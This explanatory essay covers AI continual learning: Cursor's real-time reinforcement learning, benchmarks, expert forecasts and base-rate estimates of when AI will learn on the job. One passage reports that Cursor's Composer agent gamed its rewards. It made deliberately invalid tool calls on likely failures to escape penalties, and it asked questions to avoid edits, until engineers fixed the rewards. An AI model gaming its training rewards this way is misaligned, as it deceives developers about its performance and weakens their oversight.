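Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects data and trains again every one and a half to two hours.

Jain reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

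By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
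3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

When Cursor compared versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and, like Jain's figures, come from the company itself.

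Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a call to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thus avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic had exploited that system's scoring in much the same way, and Lenat's group also had to step in.

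Cursor's system has the advantages that made Google's ad-click predictor work, including plentiful feedback from outside and engineers who watch for trouble, and applies them to a large neural network with a much broader job. The tests in step 3 also check old skills at every release. But Composer learns from all users' reactions together, so a correction from one firm may have no visible effect on that firm's next job. Jackson and colleagues write that they are exploring versions for particular organizations.

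The startup Trajectory already sells a similar service. According to Inc. Russia, customers connect an openly available model to their work software, and the platform automatically retrains it on feedback about its performance. Clients include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models to analyze contracts. This is close to learning on the job for a single employer, but a list of clients doesn't show how much the models improve.

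### Becoming a better learner

Never-ending learning required a system to use what it had learned to improve its later learning. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes this from accumulating knowledge. For example, an agent accumulates knowledge when it adds a client's rule to its notes, and improves how it learns when it finds a better way to check its notes.

The benchmark's designers describe five tiers of ability. In the lowest, people set the rules for what an agent records and when it uses those records. In the second, the agent makes these decisions itself. In the third, it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, and the top two tiers extend this to designing research and choosing research goals. The designers place products such as Codex in the lowest tier, with early signs of the second. This placement is their own judgement, because the benchmark does not score the tiers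 separately.

Qwen's improvement on the seventh puzzle is the clearest experimental sign of progress, because it had to carry over a way of investigating. The evidence on skill libraries is less encouraging. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models that Guan and colleagues tested, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less often. The main scores in these benchmarks also don't measure whether a system needs less and less experience to adapt to each new situation, which L2M's abandoned recovery metric was supposed to capture.

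Models do become better learners from one release to the next, but this improvement comes from their developers' training and may be uneven. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from experience and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

### Met by other means, or still unmet?

Someone who cares mainly about getting work done could say that the old ambition has largely come true. A pretrained model learns many new tasks from a few examples, freezing its weights protects its original skills, and regular releases keep the service going. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the case for going further without changing the weights. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, and if a context window could hold six months of work, the model might gain the same experience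 by reading it.

This argument is strongest on the first two criteria. In language and software, current models get far more from earlier learning than Thrun's robots did. The argument is weaker on the third criterion because the service outlasts the individual learner. Longer context windows would help, but the results so far are a reason for caution, since GPT-5.4 made little use of old lessons after a change even with its whole history available.

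The opposing view is that lasting improvement from a system's own work was the central aim, and that current systems achieve only a limited form of it. Notes and saved histories carry lessons forward, and Cursor's updates change the model's weights. But the best agent captured only about a quarter of the possible gain in the six-field test, four of five models showed no clear benefit from earlier puzzles, and engineers still had to repair Composer's rewards. By the programs' own criteria, this view is more accurate. Mitchell wanted a system that would keep improving over years, mostly from experience it supplied for itself, and no published result from 2025 or 2026 shows one.

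Developers may have good reasons not to pursue that aim in full. Goodhart told IBM that people trust AI partly because its weights are fixed, so it behaves the same from one day to the next. A model that learned continuously could behave differently for each user, which he said would raise security concerns.

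## What does this history say about forecasts of AI that learns on the job?

Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job currently range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Many forecasters treat this question as part of predicting when AGI will arrive (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), so a reader has to separate their dates for continual learning from their dates for AGI.

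### Forecasts with a date

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show. The models did a middling job of tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and never got better. If he rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's next suggestions improved, but it had lost his preferences by the end of the session. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. Patel's example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his tastes and audience as well as a human editor would.

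He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, so he doubted it would come within a few years. But seven years seemed to him long enough for someone to find a way, since OpenAI had released GPT-1 only seven years earlier.

Patel returned to the subject in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought the human-level version might take "another 5 to 10 years". That range includes his earlier date, but he gave no probability this time, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind. He also argued that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves.

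In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put the argument and the video-editor test to Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026. Amodei replied that the practice environments are meant to produce general ability and do not have to cover every skill. OpenAI's early models had generalized poorly when trained on a narrow range of text and much better when trained on a broad sample of the web, and he expected broader practice to have the same effect.

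Amodei had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that AI would pass the test within one to three years, and he was 95% to 99% sure that it would within ten. He also saw "a good chance" that developers would solve continual learning in the next year or two, partly because models already learn well from text in their context window. A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, and he considered longer windows a matter of engineering. Patel objected that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much less since, and that people report worse results when the context gets very long.

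Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted the earliest date, saying that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. He did not define "satisfying" in the quoted words, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether he was right. One person could point to Cursor's model updates as evidence that he was, while another could cite the head of the software company Glean, who said in November 2026 that agents still act like "Day 1 employees" (Kesslen, *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says*). Glean sells a product to fix that problem, so its chief executive is not neutral either.

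Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks agents need "about a decade" of work. One of the faults he listed is that they don't learn continually, so a user can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember. The remark comes from a Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, but it was about agents rather than AGI. Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one might hire.

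Karpathy's reason comes closest to an argument from history. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying that he has spent about 15 years seeing how people's predictions turn out, that the remaining problems look solvable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". According to Transformer, he has also estimated that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning, though there is no way to convert that estimate into a date.

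### Forecasts without a date

Other leaders agree that the problem matters but do not say when they expect a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In an interview on CMSWire, he named it among the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that AGI may require.

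Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, apparently told investors in May 2026 that continual learning is the next step after agents. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) published a collection of his remarks, warning that the wording might not be exact. In them he says that a model must be able to learn continually to count as "next generation", and that nobody has found a good method yet. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, although an investor told a Chinese newspaper that it was credible, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

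The abstract of a 2025 research conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, suggests that continual learning agents may "soon" be widely used. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a dim light bulb. The target is unusually specific, but it has no date.

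### Thirty-one years without success

A forecaster can also start with past cases. For example, someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take can first ask how long their neighbors' renovations took, then look at the plans. The neighbors' renovations are the reference class, and the time they took gives a base rate that the forecaster can adjust.

For continual learning, the difficulty is that the record contains no successes by the old programs' standard, a machine that keeps adding new kinds of skill for years. A base rate of zero would mean that success is impossible, which doesn't follow from a few decades of failure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the 18th century. Suppose each trial succeeds with an unknown probability $p$, and that before the first trial every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a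 row is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The chance of $n+m$ failures in a row is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of $n$ failures continues for another $m$ trials, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

$$P = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

There have been 31 years without success since 1995. If each year is one trial, the chance of success in the next five years is 5/37, or about 14%, by this reference's own calculation.

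Trials could also be counted by research effort instead of years, since progress may depend more on effort than on time. If researchers do as much work in the next five years as they have since 1995, those five years count as another 31 trials, and the same rule gives 31/63, or about 49%.

| What counts as one trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next five years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
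| A year since 1995 | 31 | 5 | 14% |
| A year since 1976, when Lenat conceived Eurisko | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| A year since 2018, when large-scale pretraining took off | 8 | 5 | 36% |
| A fixed amount of effort, with as much to come as since 1995 | 31 | 31 | 49% |
| A doubling of total effort, if there have been ten since 1995 | 10 | 1 | 8% |

The last two rows both assume that total effort doubles over the next five years. The forecast is 49% if each researcher-year is as likely to succeed as the one before, but 8% if progress gets harder, so that each success takes a doubling of all the effort before it.

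Counting months instead of years barely changes the result (60/433, still about 14%), but it matters whether the unit measures time, effort or something else. Counting computing power gives the most extreme result. Patel estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year, and thinks this cannot continue beyond 2030. If it continues until then and levels off, developers will use hundreds of times as much computing in the next five years as in all previous years combined, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of more than 99%. That figure is not credible, because developers use most of this computing on models whose weights they intend to freeze.

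Tom Davidson faced the same choice in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which used this kind of reasoning to estimate when AGI might arrive. He considered trials defined by calendar time, by researchers' work and by computing power. He also rejected Laplace's assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. An observer using Laplace's rule in 1995 would have given lifelong learning an 83% chance of success within five years, which is far too high for an ambitious research goal. Davidson instead set the first trial's probability using evidence such as how often comparable projects succeed, and let later failures lower it.

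If the first trial has probability $f$, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{m}{\frac{1}{f} - 1 + n + m}.$$

With $f$ at 1 in 50, the estimate based on years falls from 14% to 6%, and the one based on effort from 49% to 28%. Davidson's change makes both estimates more sensible, but the second is now almost five times the first. We can't tell from the long run of failures which estimate to use. The choice depends on how much relevant work is coming and how much it will help, so most of the arguments about the old programs are really about those two things.

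### How far to trust the record

Researchers have been confident before, which is one reason to take the record seriously. In 1996, Mitchell found it difficult to imagine machine learning without the approach that he and Thrun had developed. In 2019, Siegelmann expected fixed methods to give way "quickly" to systems that learn in the field. These statements might seem to justify adding some years to any forecast by Amodei or Douglas, on the assumption that people who work on continual learning are always too optimistic.

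But the old statements are poor material for such a correction. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts, each with a probability and a deadline. Mitchell's statement gave no probability, and "quickly" is not a deadline. NELL's builders promised daily improvement, which is testable, but they gave no date by which NELL would reach a given level. PAL was funded for five years and L2M for four, but a funding term is not a forecast of what a program will achieve. The record does show that builders' enthusiasm is weak evidence that success is near, but we can't tell from it whether what an expert expects in three years usually takes six or thirty.

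Partial progress has misled people more clearly. L2M's systems usually had a head start on new tasks, which was a real achievement, but they rarely passed the test for keeping old skills. More recently, Patel writes on Dwarkesh Podcast that developers have solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, each of which once seemed enough for AGI, yet AGI still hasn't arrived. He says that if someone had shown him a 2025 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work.

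In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within three years, systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he was still dissatisfied because he had assumed that any such system could also do much of the work in an office. Amodei's forecast was about conversation, and Patel had added the assumption about office work himself.

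The reception of Nested Learning, Google's design with fast and slow parts, suggests that the risk remains. The design excited many researchers at a large conference in late 2025. Bing Liu told Transformer that it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thought a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing. Ali Behrouz, who led the Google work, said he doubted his results were enough.

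Liu's list has three parts, counting the ability to learn without overwriting old memories. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being solved by 2031. If they are independent, the chance of solving all three is $0.7^3$, or 34%, so a forecaster who looks only at the part that is going well will be far too confident. The chance is higher if one advance could solve several parts, and it reaches 70% if either all three are solved or none are. Some researchers expect something like this. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has argued that developers need only keep scaling up their systems to get human-like learning "for free". His view has only one precedent, which is that pretraining supplied both broad knowledge and the ability to learn from a few examples.

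Short tests are a third reason for caution, since the accuracy of NELL's new beliefs fell only after a promising start. The video-editor test lasts six months, while the longest of the 2026 agent benchmarks took Claude Opus 5 about 59 hours. A good score on that benchmark is encouraging, but it would not reveal errors that build up slowly. Systems with quick, reliable feedback, like Google's ad-click predictor, are less at risk of such errors, so a forecaster should ask where an agent's corrections will come from.

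### What has changed since the old programs

Lifelong robot learning, NELL, L2M, Eurisko and CALO are a small sample, and they differed in method, goal and decade. The published record also leaves out an unknown number of other attempts. Even if the five were comparable and independent, a kind of project that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20, so five failures cannot rule out fairly good odds for the next program.

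The reasons earlier programs failed are more useful for judging these forecasts than how many failed. NELL's history is relevant to any new system that has no outside check on what it learns, even though the technology is completely different. The poor retention scores of L2M's small networks are much less relevant to a system that uses a large pretrained model and replays plenty of old data.

The most obvious change is the amount of funding. The PAL program, which paid for CALO, cost $150 million over five years. DeepSeek alone recently raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), which is more than 90 times as much before allowing for inflation. Smaller companies are working on continual learning directly. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, the startup that retrains models on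 feedback from their work, has 18 employees and recently raised $45 million. It has several competitors. By comparison, SRI's contract for the first phase of L2M was worth just over $1 million.

These sums support the higher estimates in the table, but nobody outside the companies knows what share goes to continual learning. DeepSeek also has to pay for ordinary training and for running its models. The commercial pressure to solve continual learning may also be weaker than it looks. Amodei thinks AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year without learning on the job, because broad training and long contexts will be enough for most purposes. If he is right, his company has less reason to hurry. Patel, however, believes most jobs will stay out of reach until models can learn them, which would make continual learning the most valuable problem to solve. Both men expect models to gain this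 ability eventually.

A second change is that AI now helps with AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development (CityNews, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). "Leads" means it can do most of a given task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. If this help speeds up research enough, an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 could come years earlier.

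The speed-up has so far been modest. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made the overall work 15% to 20% faster, compared with perhaps 5% six months before. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI, in its post on measuring the pace of AI development. By the table's method, if research goes 20% faster, five years would produce six years' worth of work, and the chance based on years since 1995 would rise from 14% to 16%. If research goes twice as fast, the chance would be 24%. Even a doubling would therefore raise the estimate less than the choice between measuring by time and by effort does. But the speed-up has been growing, so an estimate for 2031 should allow for more than the 2026 figure.

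People also disagree about how much AI systems could contribute to continual learning. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that attempts to have models improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and is alarmed by the prospect, thinks companies are much closer to such leaps now. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, objects on different grounds. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn will discover how to build that ability. This seems too strong, since engineers design aircraft without being able to fly. But a researcher who can't build up understanding over months would be at a real disadvantage on a problem that people have worked on for decades.

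Recent expert forecasts also weaken the case for simply adding years to current estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters about AI, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Anyone who lengthens today's estimates to correct for the optimism of 1996 or 2019 should also correct for this underestimation, which would shorten them.

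The Institute's finding is strong evidence about what models can do on the day of a test, which is what most benchmarks measure. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would improve over six months on the job, for which there is no comparable series of results. Patel draws the same distinction on Dwarkesh Podcast, where he says he thinks models have become impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. That is his impression rather than a measurement, and companies have found models very useful for programming.

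### Writing a forecast that can fail

Much of this uncertainty comes from the way people write their forecasts. Each of the old programs illustrates something that a clear forecast has to pin down:

- **The task.** CALO's evaluators could raise or lower its score by their choice of questions. A forecast should name the job in advance.
- **The duration.** NELL looked excellent after three weeks and poor after nine.
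- **The baseline.** L2M compared its systems with single-task experts and left open whether cheap retraining would have done as well.
- **The resource limit.** GDumb retrained from stored examples, and an agent can reread its whole history. Whether either counts as a solution depends on the cost.
- **The deadline.** Without one, a forecast can never turn out wrong.

A forecast should give a probability along with its deadline, so that a forecaster who says 50% isn't judged as though they had said 95%. The forecasts described above meet these requirements to varying degrees.

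| Forecast | Task | Duration | Baseline | Resource limit | Deadline and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Any white-collar work, such as video editing | Six months | A human worker | None | 2032, 50% |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Video editing | Six months | A human editor | None | One to three years, about 50% |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | The work of an employee or intern | None | A human worker | None | About a decade |
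| Douglas, for 2026 | None | None | None | None | End of 2026 |
| Oak Lab | None | None | None | 20 watts | None |

Patel's and Amodei's forecasts are the only two that come close to being scorable, and they concern nearly the same test. But a system could pass that test without learning on the job. Amodei described how an AI editor might look through Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments online, question Patel and his staff, and then start work. Within a day, such a system might match a human editor with six months in the job, but that wouldn't show that it had learned anything from six months of work. Comparing it with a copy that had the same files but no experience on the job would test this.

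The test should also limit the resources used to pass it, including engineers' time as well as computing. Dwarkesh Podcast recounts a dinner at which a biologist described judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory. If a company's engineers spent six months tuning a model to his show, it might pass his test without being able to learn on the job.

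Outsiders can sometimes supply what a forecaster left out. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this description into a prediction that people could check, and explained why its author was sceptical. Patel's test could be completed in the same way:

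> By the end of 2031, an AI system will edit a weekly show for six months, learning only from the footage, the show's files and the producer's ordinary comments. In the final month, the producer will compare episodes without knowing who edited them. The producer will like the system's episodes at least as much as those of a human editor who started on the same day, and more than those of a copy of the system that has the same files but no experience. The system will cost no more than the human's pay, and no engineer will adjust it for the show.

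A forecaster would only have to add a probability. The example covers one job, so passing it would not confirm Patel's claim about white-collar work in general. The example also leaves out retention, which the producer could test by bringing back a format from the first month.

The outcome of a single forecast, even a well-written one, reveals little about the forecaster. Suppose someone trusts Patel and Amodei equally, and each forecast implies a chance of success that stays constant from year to year. Amodei's gives a 50% chance that AI passes the video-editor test by early 2029, and Patel's gives about 24% for the same three years. If AI passes in time, this person's confidence that Amodei's forecast is the better one should rise from 50% to 68%. If it doesn't, their confidence in Patel's should rise from 50% to 60%.

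More forecasts would help if they resolved sooner and covered different abilities. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum discussion, proposes that forecasters break AGI into problems such as continual learning and planning, and estimate each one separately. Forecasters could do the same for learning on the job, with separate estimates for one month and six months, and for one kind of work and several. Some would resolve within a year, and a forecaster who was wrong about the first month could revise the estimate for the sixth.
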